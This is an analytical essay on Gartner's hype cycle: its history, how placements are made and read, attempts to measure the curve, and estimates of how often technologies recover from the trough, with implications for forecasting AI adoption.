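# Hype cycles and adoption forecasts: the record for 3D printing, the Internet of Things and augmented reality, and what it implies for AI

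## What a hype cycle is and what it claims

People who run factories, hospitals or public budgets regularly hear that a new technology will transform their industry within ten years. They have to decide how much of this to believe long before the ten years are up, and much of what they hear comes from people with something to sell. The claims can be enormous. In 2014 the NZ Herald reprinted a Slate article that quoted a caption saying virtual reality was about to change 13 things, including gaming, medicine, sports, education and reality. Virtual reality is a headset display that replaces the wearer's view of the real world. The caption gave no date or number, so nobody could plan a budget around it.

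The hype cycle is the best-known aid for judging such claims. It is a curve on which analysts at Gartner, a research and advisory company, place new technologies as they pass from early excitement through disappointment to ordinary use. Gartner has published it since 1995. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center, commenting on the 2014 chart, called it widely used and accepted in the tech community but conceded that it is not based specifically on data.

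### The five phases

The line climbs steeply, drops, and then climbs again more slowly until it levels off. Gartner divides it into five phases. In the first, the innovation trigger, a breakthrough or early demonstration gets people interested, often before anyone has a usable product. Press coverage then builds to the peak of inflated expectations (the peak, for short), when there are some success stories but many more failures. In the trough of disillusionment, trials disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers go under. Investors keep investing only if the surviving suppliers improve their products enough to satisfy early customers. On the slope of enlightenment, more firms work out what the technology is good for, and second- and third-generation products appear. Mainstream adoption begins at the plateau of productivity.

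In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) estimate that when a technology leaves the trough, often well under 5 percent of its potential market has adopted it. They put the start of the plateau at about 30 percent.

Radio frequency identification (RFID), which lets companies track stock using tags that a machine reads by radio, is one example of a hype cycle. Davidson (2009), in *A model for picking technology winners?*, recounts that press excitement peaked when Wal-Mart demanded that all its suppliers use the tags. Companies found the tags difficult to put into use, and adoption slowed dramatically. RFID recovered, but in a smaller role. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that people had at first claimed a huge variety of uses for RFID, and that it later settled into narrower ones, such as tracking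 products in warehouses and on shop shelves.

Most technologies conform to the shape, Linden and Fenn write for Gartner, "because the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". The Slate article, which draws on an interview with Jackie Fenn, the analyst who devised the chart, explains the mechanism more concretely. An idea can reach magazine covers in a few months, while a polished consumer product takes years or even decades. In between, reporters want a new story and early customers are stuck with prototypes.

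Gartner's documents differ in how strongly they claim that technologies follow the cycle. In 2003 Linden and Fenn expected most technologies to go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment "inevitably", although they listed exceptions. Text messaging had spread with almost no peak or trough, and virtual reality had shrunk to niche uses after the hype of the 1980s. In Gartner's recent talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker says only that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau. This weaker version is easier to defend but much less useful, because people already know that a technology might succeed. Outside researchers dispute how many technologies follow the full cycle.

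### Where the curve came from

The idea is older than Gartner's chart. Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, an article for the trade magazine Enterprise Systems Journal, drew two curves over the same period. The "usability curve" showed how useful a technology was to corporate computing departments. "Publicity velocity" showed how much people talked about it, which one could gauge by counting trade-press articles, conferences and the buzzwords in vendors' advertisements. Publicity came first, as it did with DB2, IBM's database software for large computers. IBM announced DB2 in 1983 and released it in 1985, but it only became usable in 1987, and by 1990 it dominated its market. Publicity was heaviest between 1983 and 1985, when the product was of little use to anyone.

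Fosdick, a consultant and industry analyst, attributed this largely to incentives. Editors needed headlines, and vendors needed to look current. Analysts, Fosdick included, could charge good money for a talk on the latest trends but could not make money from one on mature software. Fosdick admitted being unable to verify the drawing with numbers. Later users also tend to forget that the usability curve describes a technology that succeeds and does not imply that any particular technology will.

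Fenn's report for Gartner, "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle", followed in 1995. The blogger David Gerard traces both the graph and the name to Fosdick's article, and Fosdick complains that Gartner often used the idea without credit. Linden and Fenn do mention Fosdick, in a parenthesis, as one of several people who had noticed that hype precedes maturity. Fenn wrote the 1995 report as a one-off, but clients at conferences kept asking for an update, and it became an annual series. By the early 2010s Gartner was publishing 90 hype cycles a year across different industries and fields and had profiled 1,963 innovations, according to The Irish Times.

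In 2008 Fenn and Raskino turned the chart into a management method in their book *Mastering the Hype Cycle*. In the excerpt published in *Don't Believe the (Tech) Hype* (Cone, 2008), a firm decides how much risk it will take, tracks candidate innovations along the curve, ranks them, and projects how fast each will move before choosing when to adopt. Davidson's review of the book lists the four mistakes it warns against: adopting too early, giving up too soon, adopting too late and hanging on too long. One of the book's cases compares two British supermarket chains. Safeway took up loyalty cards early, made little use of the data and dropped the scheme. Tesco kept its cards, used the data to change its prices and stock, and grew into the third-largest retailer in the world. The case illustrates the advice but doesn't test it, because Fenn and Raskino chose it knowing the outcome.

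The book was part of a broader change in the chart's purpose, from an "adopter beware" message to a guide to when to invest. Pollock and Williams, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, describe this change in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of their book *After Hype* (2026). They also note that economic cycles are a series of ups and downs, whereas Fenn's cycle shows a recovery after the trough.

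Gartner has done well out of this kind of advice. Its *2025 Annual Report* puts revenue for the year at $6.5 billion. About $5.1 billion of that came from research and advisory subscriptions, which 13,300 organisations buy, and most of the rest from conferences and consulting. The division that serves heads of IT and their teams accounts for more than three quarters of the subscription business by contract value. Gartner also advises technology vendors on which products to bet on and how to price them. The full hype cycle research is for paying clients, so most other people see only the chart or news coverage of it. Gartner therefore earns money from interest in new technology among both buyers and sellers, which is the sort of incentive Fosdick was warning about, although this doesn't make the placements biased.

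### Attention, maturity, adoption and transformation

Many people misread the curve because its single line stands for several different things. Attention is how much people talk about a technology and expect from it. Technical maturity is how well the technology works, what it costs and how much specialist help it needs. Adoption is the share of a stated population of people or firms that uses it at a stated intensity. Transformation is a measurable change in how an industry or daily life works, and the original claim was usually about this.

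Fosdick's cases show how widely these can diverge. With DB2, attention ran years ahead of maturity and then faded just as adoption peaked. The operating system UNIX had become suitable for business use by the late 1980s, but in 1992 Fosdick was still waiting for the market share its promoters had predicted a decade earlier. The most instructive case is expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Fortune magazine ran articles in the mid-1980s saying that they would alter commercial computing by 1990, and industry analysts said that traditional programmers would be obsolete within a decade. Companies did adopt expert systems on a large scale once the software worked alongside their existing programs, but it became a tool for programmers rather than a replacement for them. Judged by adoption alone, the forecasts would have seemed successful.

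The labels on Gartner's chart don't make clear what the curve measures. In 2003 the vertical axis showed "visibility". Gartner later changed it to "expectations", which Raskino explained as people's belief in the future value of a technology. Raskino also said that the curve has two components, a wave of social excitement and then the spread of actual use. Gerard agrees with a reader who objected that the line tracks something completely different after the bottom of the trough. Gartner's own account supports this objection, since Linden and Fenn attribute the first part of the curve mainly to media hype and the second mainly to better performance and growing adoption.

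A technology can reach the plateau without being widely used. The 30 percent is a share of the technology's target audience, which may be small, and Linden and Fenn say that the plateau's height depends on whether the technology is broadly applicable or benefits only a niche. A technology that a third of the firms in one specialised trade have adopted can be on the plateau even if people outside the trade haven't noticed it.

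Adoption also has its own curve, the diffusion curve, which is older than the hype cycle. It plots the total number of people who have adopted a successful technology against time, and it usually looks like a stretched-out S. It rises slowly at first, steepens as people copy earlier adopters, and flattens at a ceiling when nearly everyone who is going to adopt has done so. *A Framework for Predicting Emerging Technology Adoption* gives the customary breakdown: about 2.5 percent of eventual adopters are innovators, 13.5 percent early adopters, 34 percent early majority, 34 percent late majority and 16 percent laggards. Because these are shares of the people who end up adopting, they can't be used to predict how many people that will be. Even a product that only ever reaches 4 percent of households has laggards. If Linden and Fenn's figures are right, the peak and trough of the hype cycle both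 occur on the flat left end of the S, when adoption is far too low for anyone to estimate the ceiling from it.

### Placements and forecasts

Gartner's analysts give each technology a placement, which is a point on the curve and an estimated time to the plateau. According to The Register (2014), they placed wearable devices, consumer 3D printing and the Internet of Things (physical objects with sensors or controls that exchange data over a network) at the peak that year and already heading for the trough. They estimated that quantum computing was more than ten years from mainstream adoption. A numerical forecast instead predicts a quantity for a given date, such as units sold, revenue or the share of households that will own something by 2020.

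Forecasts and hype-cycle placements fail in different ways. Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone with decent data can work out how far off it was or how many years late the figure was reached. A placement is wrong if the technology never recovers, skips the trough, or takes twenty years instead of the predicted five. This is harder to establish, because "expectations" have no unit and it is often unclear who the target audience was. One kind of statement can also be right when the other is wrong. UNIX fits the hype curve well, with loud publicity, then a usable product, then quiet adoption, but predictions of its market share still failed. A technology can also meet its sales forecast without ever going through a trough.

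Both kinds of statement can be checked against the record of 3D printing, the Internet of Things and augmented reality. 3D printers build objects layer by layer from a digital file, and augmented reality lays digital images over a view of the real world, on a phone or through glasses. Companies, analysts and journalists promoted all three technologies heavily in the early 2010s. Dice (2014) named 3D printing and augmented-reality devices, along with cloud computing, among the technologies that had already been on Gartner's curve. The Internet of Things was moving along it fast. In the Irish Times interview, from around 2013, Raskino placed it about midway up the climb, and by August 2014 it was at the peak. Forecasters made numerical predictions about these technologies, mostly with target dates between 2020 and 2026, so their forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

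The three technologies also differ from one another. Promoters pitched 3D printing to both households and factories, which are very different markets. The Internet of Things covers a huge variety of devices, so any total depends on what the forecaster counts. Augmented reality can mean an app on a phone that people already own or glasses that they would have to buy and wear.

Three technologies are too few to give a success rate, and these three were chosen because people hyped them. They are better evidence about forecasts made near a peak of hype than about new technologies in general. Gerard points out that the smartphone appeared on Gartner's chart in 2006 already on the "slope of enlightenment", apparently without having had a peak.

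## How Gartner places a technology, and how to read the placement

Linden and Fenn explain that Gartner's analysts place a technology by consensus, not by calculation from data, after considering how much hype there is about it and how mature it is. While little is known about how well the technology works, its position depends mainly on hype. Hype counts for less once there is information about performance and adoption. A dot near the peak therefore means mostly that people are excited, and a dot on the slope of enlightenment means mostly that the products have improved. An analyst can judge the excitement correctly without knowing whether the technology will ever succeed.

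Gartner currently describes its evidence as research, surveys and conversations with technology suppliers and clients. Suppliers often know the most about a young technology, but they are also trying to sell it. The analysts also have many technologies to cover. Gartner now produces more than 130 hype cycles a year, up from 90 in the early 2010s, according to its article *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. Linden and Fenn give no scoring rule and don't explain how analysts settle disagreements, so an outsider can't repeat the exercise to check the result.

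Linden and Fenn list signs of each phase, many of which an outsider can check. On the way up to the peak, products are expensive and need a lot of customisation. Bluetooth headsets cost $200 in 2002, when Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. At the peak, small vendors crowd into the market. On the slope, services make up less of each sale because customers need less help, and by the plateau the product more or less works out of the box.

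### The time to plateau

The published charts use symbols to show the estimated time to plateau: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Another symbol marks technologies that the analysts expect to become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

Readers need the symbol because they can't tell the number of years from the dot's position. Gartner labels the horizontal axis "time", but most of its charts show many technologies on a single date, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*, an online reference page that reproduces much of Gartner's wording. Technologies move along the line at different speeds, so one dot can be two years from the plateau while its neighbour is more than ten years away.

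Linden and Fenn distinguish three speeds:

| Speed | Time to go through the cycle | Signs | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | 2 to 4 years | High value, easy to use, several strong vendors, runs on existing infrastructure, spreads quickly from consumers to companies | Instant messaging, text messaging |
| Normal | 5 to 8 years | Few obstacles | None |
| Long-fuse | 10 to 20 years | Science-fiction appeal, needs new science or infrastructure, regulatory problems, scarce skills, big changes to how firms work | E-mail, the internet, nanotechnology |

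The signs are sensible, and a buyer could use them without the curve. A technology that needs new infrastructure and retrained staff will usually take longer than one that runs on equipment people already own. But the signs are much easier to apply in hindsight. Linden and Fenn concede that the most extreme of the fastest-moving technologies are difficult to detect in advance. Gartner missed a major one, tablet computers, which it had predicted would take much longer than they did, according to *Believe the hype*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY.

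Gartner has also shortened its estimate of how long the cycle takes. In 2003 it said a normal technology took five to eight years. It now says an innovation often takes three to five, and that some drop out before completing it. Either technologies now move faster or Gartner is counting differently, so old and new placements may not be directly comparable.

The point at which a technology counts as having arrived is also somewhat vague. Linden and Fenn's 30 percent covers members of the target audience who have adopted the technology or are adopting it, so a company halfway through an installation counts. Gartner's current public descriptions give no percentage and describe the innovation only as going mainstream. The exact threshold makes little difference if adoption is fast. On an S-curve that climbs from 10 to 90 percent of the audience in five and a half years, lowering the threshold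 from 30 to 20 percent brings the arrival date forward by only about eight months. But a technology whose adoption stalls at 25 percent would pass the lower threshold and never reach the higher one.

The choice of audience usually matters more. In 2003 Linden and Fenn put speech recognition on the slope of enlightenment for call centres but in the trough for desktop computers. CIO Wiki describes it as already climbing the plateau on Gartner's first chart, in the 1990s. By the time of WHYY's report, when the Internet of Things was at the peak, speech recognition was the only technology on the plateau. These placements don't form a single forward path. They probably refer to different products for different users, so a claim that "speech recognition has reached the plateau" could have been right or wrong in any of those years, depending on which product and users the speaker meant.

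### What the height means

Gartner changed the label on the vertical axis from "visibility" to "expectations" in 2009. The reason given in the text that CIO Wiki reproduces is that a technology in the trough may still be very visible because it is getting so much bad press. The new label better describes what analysts are trying to judge, but expectations are harder to check than visibility. Anyone with a newspaper archive can count articles, whereas a researcher measuring expectations has to decide whose expectations count, then ask those people or infer their views from what they write.

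Readers also can't use the height to compare technologies. Linden and Fenn explain that each technology has its own scale, which depends on how important people think it is to business and society. Their example is mesh networks, in which wireless devices pass on each other's signals. A mesh network at the top of its curve might get less attention than web services, which let programs exchange data over the internet, because few people outside the wireless industry had any reason to care about mesh networks. Gartner still draws all the dots on the same line, so two technologies side by side at the peak could differ greatly in how much people are talking about them.

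### Phoenixes, ghosts and other exceptions

Some technologies don't complete the journey, or don't complete it under their own name. Linden and Fenn describe several ways this can happen:

- A technology becomes embedded, which means that it survives as a feature of other products. This happened to "push" technology, which sends people information without their asking for it each time.
- It splits into several technologies. Grid computing, which pools the power of many machines, divided into commercial and scientific versions.
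- A "phoenix" goes through enthusiasm and disappointment again and again. Linden and Fenn's examples include artificial intelligence, intelligent agents and biometrics.
- A "ghost" basically works, but too few people want it. It stays in the trough for a long time before it dies or re-emerges. Interactive television was one.
- Some technologies go extinct because a competitor overtakes them, as digital high-definition television did with the analogue kind.
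- Others shrink to a niche, as virtual reality did, along with expert systems and other AI techniques from the 1980s.

Software agents are an example of a phoenix. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, quote a 1996 article warning that any information-based organisation that failed to invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, its author admitted in another article that the assumptions had been too high. Interest in agents returned with web services in the following decade and has returned again with AI assistants. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen do not conclude that agents will disappoint again, since neural networks also went through several hype cycles before their breakthrough in the 2010s. The term "phoenix" describes a technology's past, and using it as a forecast requires a further assumption.

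With this many categories, it's hard to see what could count against the model. A technology that spreads quickly with no trough was fast-track, one that fades was a ghost or went extinct, and one that keeps coming back is a phoenix. Video on demand is on two of the 2003 lists, as a long-fuse technology and as a ghost. It has since become an ordinary way to watch television, and both labels fit, because long-fuse technologies arrive eventually and ghosts can re-emerge. Fast-track technologies are the oddest case. Linden and Fenn describe them as going through the hype cycle in two to four years while bypassing the peak and the trough, the two phases that distinguish the hype cycle from an ordinary adoption curve.

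Two kinds of claim about the hype cycle can be tested. Linden and Fenn write that *most* technologies conform to it, and a researcher can test this by fixing the definitions in advance and counting how many past technologies had a peak, a trough and a recovery. A single placement can also be tested, as long as it comes with a date and an identifiable audience. But the claim that a technology "is following the hype cycle" can't be tested while the technology is still somewhere in the middle.

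In 2003, Gartner's Linden and Fenn called the hype cycle a useful educational tool and recommended other methods for deciding which technologies to put first, such as scorecards that rate the options against each other. They thought it was most useful for explaining to colleagues why the planning department's advice differs from press coverage. These modest claims are hard to object to, but Gartner also tells prospective clients that the method shows "how a technology or application will evolve over time", which is a forecast. Clients who buy it as a forecast should want to see its track record.

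### A bell plus an S-curve

The hype cycle curve is the sum of two simpler curves. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, separate hyped expectations from the technology's development, which follows an S-curve. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the hype as a bell-shaped curve. The S-curve looks like the diffusion curve, but it measures how well the technology works, not how many people use it.

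Gartner publishes no formula for the combined curve. The following one is only an illustration, but it makes it possible to see what the shape depends on:

h(t) = A · exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) + K / (1 + exp(−r(t − c)))

Here h is the height of the curve t years after the trigger. The first term is the bell, where A is its height, m is the year it peaks, and s sets its width. The second term is the S-curve, where K is the level at which maturity settles, c is the year it reaches half that level, and r sets how steeply it climbs.

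Suppose hype peaks at 100 in year 3, with s = 1.2 and r = 0.8. The table gives the height of the curve for three technologies with the same hype. One matures late (K = 60, c = 9), one matures early (K = 60, c = 4), and one never matures (K = 0).

| Year | Matures late | Matures early | Never matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 119 | 100 |
| 5 | 27 | 66 | 25 |
| 6 | 9 | 54 | 4 |
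| 7 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 30 | 59 | 0 |
| 12 | 55 | 60 | 0 |

The technology that matures late follows the classic hype cycle, with a peak of about 100, a trough of about 9 and a recovery to 55. When the technology matures early, the trough nearly disappears. The curve drops to 54 and then rises slowly to 60, which most people would describe as a burst of excitement settling down. Hype therefore leads to a deep trough only if the working product arrives much later.

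For a buyer, the most important comparison is between the technology that matures late and the one that never does. Their curves differ by about one point out of 100 over the first four years. News coverage and search traffic fluctuate by far more than that, so no one could tell the two apart by the attention they get. Even in year 6, when one stands at 9 and the other at 4, both look like failures. Someone who calls a slump "just the trough" is assuming that K is greater than zero, and the slump itself is no evidence of that. Evidence about K has to come from the technology, for example from falling prices or repeat orders.

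A more basic objection is that hype and maturity don't share a unit. CIO Wiki argues that the two curves can't simply be added without a proven mathematical relation between them. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen similarly complain that researchers have only sketched how the two interact, which leaves firms and investors with little guidance on when to get in or out. In the example above, the trough looks deep partly because of the arbitrary choice to have hype peak at 100 and maturity settle at 60.

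Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, try to supply the missing link between Gartner's bell and S-curve for technologies that come out of basic science. They assume that the number of papers published each year on a new idea follows a bell curve. Inventors draw on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so the number of patents each year follows the running total of papers, after a delay. The running total of a bell curve is an S-curve, and adding the two gives something very like Gartner's drawing. This explains why the S-curve should come after the bell. But Campani and Vaglio apply the model only to ideas that do generate a useful technology, so they assume the recovery, and the model can't be used to predict one.

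They tested it on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), the materials in many phone and television screens, using more than 8,000 papers and roughly 20,000 patents. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Both sets of data had about the expected shape, but the combined curve had no trough because the delay between the two was too short. They had to choose the relative heights of the two curves themselves, and set the peak for papers at 1 and the peak for patents at 0.5.

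### Measuring the curve

A researcher could honestly report any of three hype curves from the OLED data, depending on whether they count papers, patents or both. The number of papers rises and falls, which looks like a fad. The number of patents climbs and levels off, which looks like steady success. The combined count peaks and then settles without a dip.

*The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, a review by the management researchers Shi and Herniman (2023), reports that most researchers who try to measure a hype cycle use patents, media coverage or online searches as a stand-in for visibility. Shi and Herniman doubt that any one measure applies equally to everyone involved. Early adopters read technical publications and late adopters follow the mainstream press, so each group can have its own hype at a different time. The number of articles in trade journals will therefore tend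 to peak before the number in national newspapers.

News counts are also ambiguous at the far end of the curve, where a count that never recovers could mean that the technology failed or that it succeeded completely. Attention fades even from successes, as it did from DB2, because journalists don't write stories about things that everyone already uses. Search counts have a similar weakness, since people stop looking up a technology's name once they know what it is or start searching for a brand instead.

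Sales have the opposite bias, since there may be few or none to count at the peak. Cumulative sales also can't fall, so a chart of them will never show a trough, even if every buyer has stopped using the product. Annual sales and active users are more informative because both can go down.

Some researchers have tried to measure expectations more directly. Shi and Herniman describe a study by Alkemade and Suurs, who analysed several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype in all three biofuel technologies they studied. Unlike a count of articles, this method can separate praise from complaint, but it takes a lot of work, and somebody still has to decide which statements matter.

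Researchers also have to be careful about how they fit a curve to their data. *Simulating Hype Cycle Curves with Mathematical Functions* (2018) uses 4,772 Japanese newspaper articles about cloud computing and two kinds of business software. For the combined curve, the best fit was a polynomial of degree nine, which accounted for more than 97 percent of the variation. Such a polynomial has ten adjustable numbers and can change direction up to eight times, so it could follow almost any smooth series of ups and downs. It also rises or falls ever more steeply soon after the data end. A good fit of this kind describes the coverage so far but has no value as a forecast.

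### A checklist for reading one placement

1. **Write down the year and the full title of the chart.** The same technology can be in different phases on charts for different industries, and a news story about the chart will often leave the title out.
2. **Find the target audience.** The paid report, which cost $7,500 according to WHYY, has a detailed analysis of each innovation. If you can't get hold of Gartner's definition, choose one yourself and make clear that it is yours.
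3. **Turn the estimate into a number and a date.** Suppose a 2025 chart gives a tool for hospitals five to ten years, and the audience is 6,000 hospitals. The claim is then that about 1,800 of them will have adopted it, or be adopting it, at some point between 2030 and 2035.
4. **Look up how many have adopted it now.** If the answer is under 5 percent, the position of the dot depends mostly on hype and says very little about how far adoption will eventually go.
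5. **Compare earlier charts.** An estimate of five to ten years should have shrunk after five years. If it hasn't, the analysts have been postponing the date. Check for changes of name as well, because a technology that has split or become part of something else may seem to have vanished.
6. **Look for evidence that doesn't depend on publicity.** Prices, repeat orders and the amount of outside help that customers need are all better guides to maturity than the number of articles.
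7. **Decide now what would count as a miss.** If the tool ends up in 200 specialist hospitals, someone will be able to call it a niche success. Anyone who wrote down 1,800 beforehand will know that the forecast failed.

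## How often technologies follow the curve

Linden and Fenn wrote in 2003 that most technologies conform to the hype cycle, but they gave no count. People who have since looked for the full sequence in Gartner's charts have found it in only a minority of cases. The best available estimates, both rough, are that about one technology in five goes through the full sequence and that a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover.

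Academic reviewers seem to disagree about the evidence for the hype cycle. In 2014 Campani and Vaglio wrote that researchers had had little success in verifying the cycle, and that its popularity seemed to be taken as proof. Shi and Herniman later complained that researchers had done little except confirm that hype cycles exist. The two pairs probably mean different things by the cycle. Researchers can fairly easily show that excitement about a technology rises and falls, but it is much harder to show that a recovery normally follows, which is what a buyer looking at a technology in the trough needs to know.

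### Case studies and the energy charts

Several researchers have studied individual hypes in detail. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) compare internet telephony (VoIP) with gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They wanted to explain why hype cycles have different shapes in different fields. No existing theory did this, and Gartner draws the same curve for every technology.

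VoIP did recover. In *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, Fenn (2002) described it as finally leaving the trough after a long time there, as companies put it to real use. But van Lente and colleagues set out to study hypes, so their cases can't show how common hype is, let alone how often technologies recover from it. The study of Dutch biofuels has the same limitation.

Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's hype cycles for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies, and looked at how Gartner had treated each one over the years. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they also counted news articles to measure visibility and search requests to measure public interest. After comparing these counts with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They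 wanted Gartner to base its placements on a mathematical model.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) also searched Gartner's records for hype cycles, compared the progress Gartner reported with Google news and search data, and found "incongruences" in the reports. The two papers amount to a single negative test because they share an author and use the same 46 technologies and three test cases.

That test is also better evidence against where Gartner placed technologies on the curve than against the curve's general shape. Mark Raskino of Gartner told The Irish Times that hype cycles can last 10 to 30 years. Customer relationship management, the practice of recording and using information about a firm's customers, took about 20. If Raskino is right, few energy technologies could have completed the cycle in seven years of charts, even if all of them eventually would.

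### Counting technologies on the annual charts

*8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviews how past hype cycles turned out. Mullany wrote it after a quick search found no useful review of them. It covers every Gartner hype cycle for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. This is Gartner's best-known chart, and more than 200 different technologies had appeared on it.

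Mullany found that Gartner had identified "just a handful" of technologies early, and that these had then moved somewhat predictably through the whole cycle. The passage, quoted in Virgin Media Business' *Reaching the plateau* (2017), names cloud computing, 3D printing, natural language search and electronic ink. These four make up 2 percent of the 200 technologies. Mullany also found that Gartner had failed to spot most of the period's important technologies early in their adoption.

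Mullany therefore concluded that the median technology doesn't obey the hype cycle, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. Mullany thought people believe in the cycle because they remember past predictions as better than they were, and because they remember successful technologies, which are all around them, more easily than failed ones.

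The Economist (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work using Gartner's placements and some analysis of its own. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of breakthrough technologies move from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others become widely used without these swings. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

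These are the most useful published figures on the question, but they come from a magazine column that describes its method in a few sentences. The Economist doesn't list the technologies or explain how it classified them, so nobody else can repeat the count. It also quotes Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who warns that it is hard to say much definitively from "vibe-based data".

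The Economist's figure of a fifth is ten times Mullany's 2 percent, even though both started from Gartner's charts. Much of the difference probably comes from what each counted. Mullany was grading Gartner as well as the technologies, so a technology qualified only if Gartner's analysts spotted it early and its dot then moved along the curve roughly as expected. The Economist asked only whether a technology had gone through the stages, so it could count one that boomed, slumped and recovered while Gartner wasn't tracking it.

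They also disagree about individual cases, which is more worrying. Mullany gives cloud computing as one of his four examples of a technology that followed the cycle. The Economist gives it as a counterexample, saying that it rose in a nearly straight line, "with no euphoria and no bust". (Raskino, speaking in about 2013, put it at the very top of the peak and thought it might be stalling.) 3D printing is also on Mullany's list, but The Economist includes a 3D printer in every home among the hopes that collapsed and haven't come back, though they may just mean different markets. Still, if two careful readers of the same charts can disagree about half of the clearest examples, the classification of the other 200 can't be very reliable.

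*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, says that a study of 151 technologies demonstrated that most of them go through all five stages before becoming widely accepted. The study is *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-oja, Lauraeus and Knudsen (2020), and its abstract does not report this. They used Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017 to calculate several indices and rank the technologies. Augmented reality came first and quantum computing third. Gartner had said in 2014 that quantum computing was more than ten years from mainstream adoption, so a high rank can hardly mean that a technology had finished the cycle. If Raskino's range is right, ten years of charts would also be too short to follow most technologies through all five stages.

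### Why the counts are rough

Raskino says that a technology sometimes changes its name as it comes out of the trough, especially if people had overhyped it. Software rented over the internet was a disappointment when its vendors were called application service providers, but succeeded as "software as a service". At the time of the interview, 3D printing was starting to be called "additive manufacturing". A researcher who traces technologies through old charts by name would record rented software as two technologies, one that never recovered and another that succeeded with little trouble. Both errors would make the hype cycle look rarer than it is.

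Other technologies merge with something else or drop off the chart without explanation. Some failed, while others may have become too ordinary to count as emerging or been replaced by something more exciting. The emerging technologies chart also shows only a selection of the innovations Gartner tracks, so a technology might go through a trough and recovery on a specialist chart that neither Mullany nor The Economist was following.

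The recoveries are uncertain too. If the only evidence that a technology has arrived is its position on Gartner's plateau, then Gartner is assessing its own predictions. Gartner's 1995 chart already placed speech recognition on the plateau, but in Mullany's view the technology didn't match human listeners until advances in the roughly two years before 2016, and perhaps not even then. A count based on Gartner's charts would record a success two decades before most people had a system that understood them.

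Public expectations aren't necessarily a better test of recovery than Gartner's verdict. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida argue in *Mirage of maturity* (2026) that social dynamics alone can produce the whole hype cycle, including the recovery, whether or not the technology matures or spreads. If they are right, a technology can become fashionable again without becoming more useful, so a researcher would have to measure adoption directly to establish a recovery.

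The opposite mistake is to treat a small dip as a trough. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a temporary fall in traffic to generative AI websites in 2023, followed by renewed growth as companies released better models. The researchers suspect that university holidays partly caused the fall, but anyone who defined a trough as a few months of falling visits would have concluded that generative AI had already passed through it.

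The measured recovery rate also depends on when the count ends. A technology that entered the trough a year before that date will look like a failure even if it later recovers. The Economist acknowledges this when it says that some technologies have not come back "or at least not yet". The mix of technologies changes with the economy too. In 2002 Fenn noted an unusually large number in the trough, because so many had entered the market during the investment boom of the late 1990s and then disappointed. A boom probably brings in more weak ideas, so the recovery rate for one period may not hold for another.

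### The odds of leaving the trough

Gartner's curve always rises again after the trough, but The Economist estimates that only about four in ten technologies do. This is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases, and it can change a decision. Suppose a hospital can spend $1 million now to prepare for a technology that is in the trough. It will gain $2 million if the technology recovers and nothing if it doesn't. A manager who trusts the curve expects a net gain of $1 million. With a four in ten chance of recovery, the expected benefit is $800,000, so the hospital should expect to lose $200,000.

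The fifth and the four in ten are easy to confuse. The fifth is a share of all the technologies, including those that never had a trough. The four in ten is a share of only those that fell into one. Imagine 100 technologies, of which 20 complete the whole sequence. If those 20 are four-tenths of the technologies that entered the trough, then 50 entered it and 30 never got out. The remaining 50 avoided the trough altogether, either because they spread smoothly or because they never attracted much excitement in the first place. (The Economist doesn't publish the figure of 50. It follows if both estimates describe the same group.)

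The one-fifth figure is the right one for judging whether Gartner's curve describes technologies in general. For a technology already in the trough, the right figure is four in ten, and someone who used one-fifth instead would be twice as pessimistic as the evidence warrants.

Gartner's Raskino told The Irish Times that about 40 percent of the innovations the company tracks eventually reach the plateau and that the rest get stuck somewhere along the curve. That share covers all the innovations, whether or not they go through the trough. If 40 of the 100 imaginary technologies reach the plateau and 20 of those 40 go through the trough, the other 20 must come from the 50 that avoid it. The success rate is then 40 percent in both groups, so a technology in the trough is as likely to reach the plateau as one that avoids it.

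The exact match is a coincidence, since the two figures come from different samples about a decade apart. But the figures don't support the idea that a slump is a sign of progress, or the opposite view that a technology is finished once the press turns against it.

The four-in-ten figure could be off by quite a lot. The table shows how it would change if some of the 50 technologies were misclassified. The corrections are hypothetical, but each corresponds to one of the problems with the counts.

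| Assumption | Recovered | Entered the trough | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's estimates are right | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 10 of the failures entered too recently to judge, so they are left out | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 5 of the failures recovered under another name | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 5 of the recoveries were premature verdicts | 15 | 50 | 30% |

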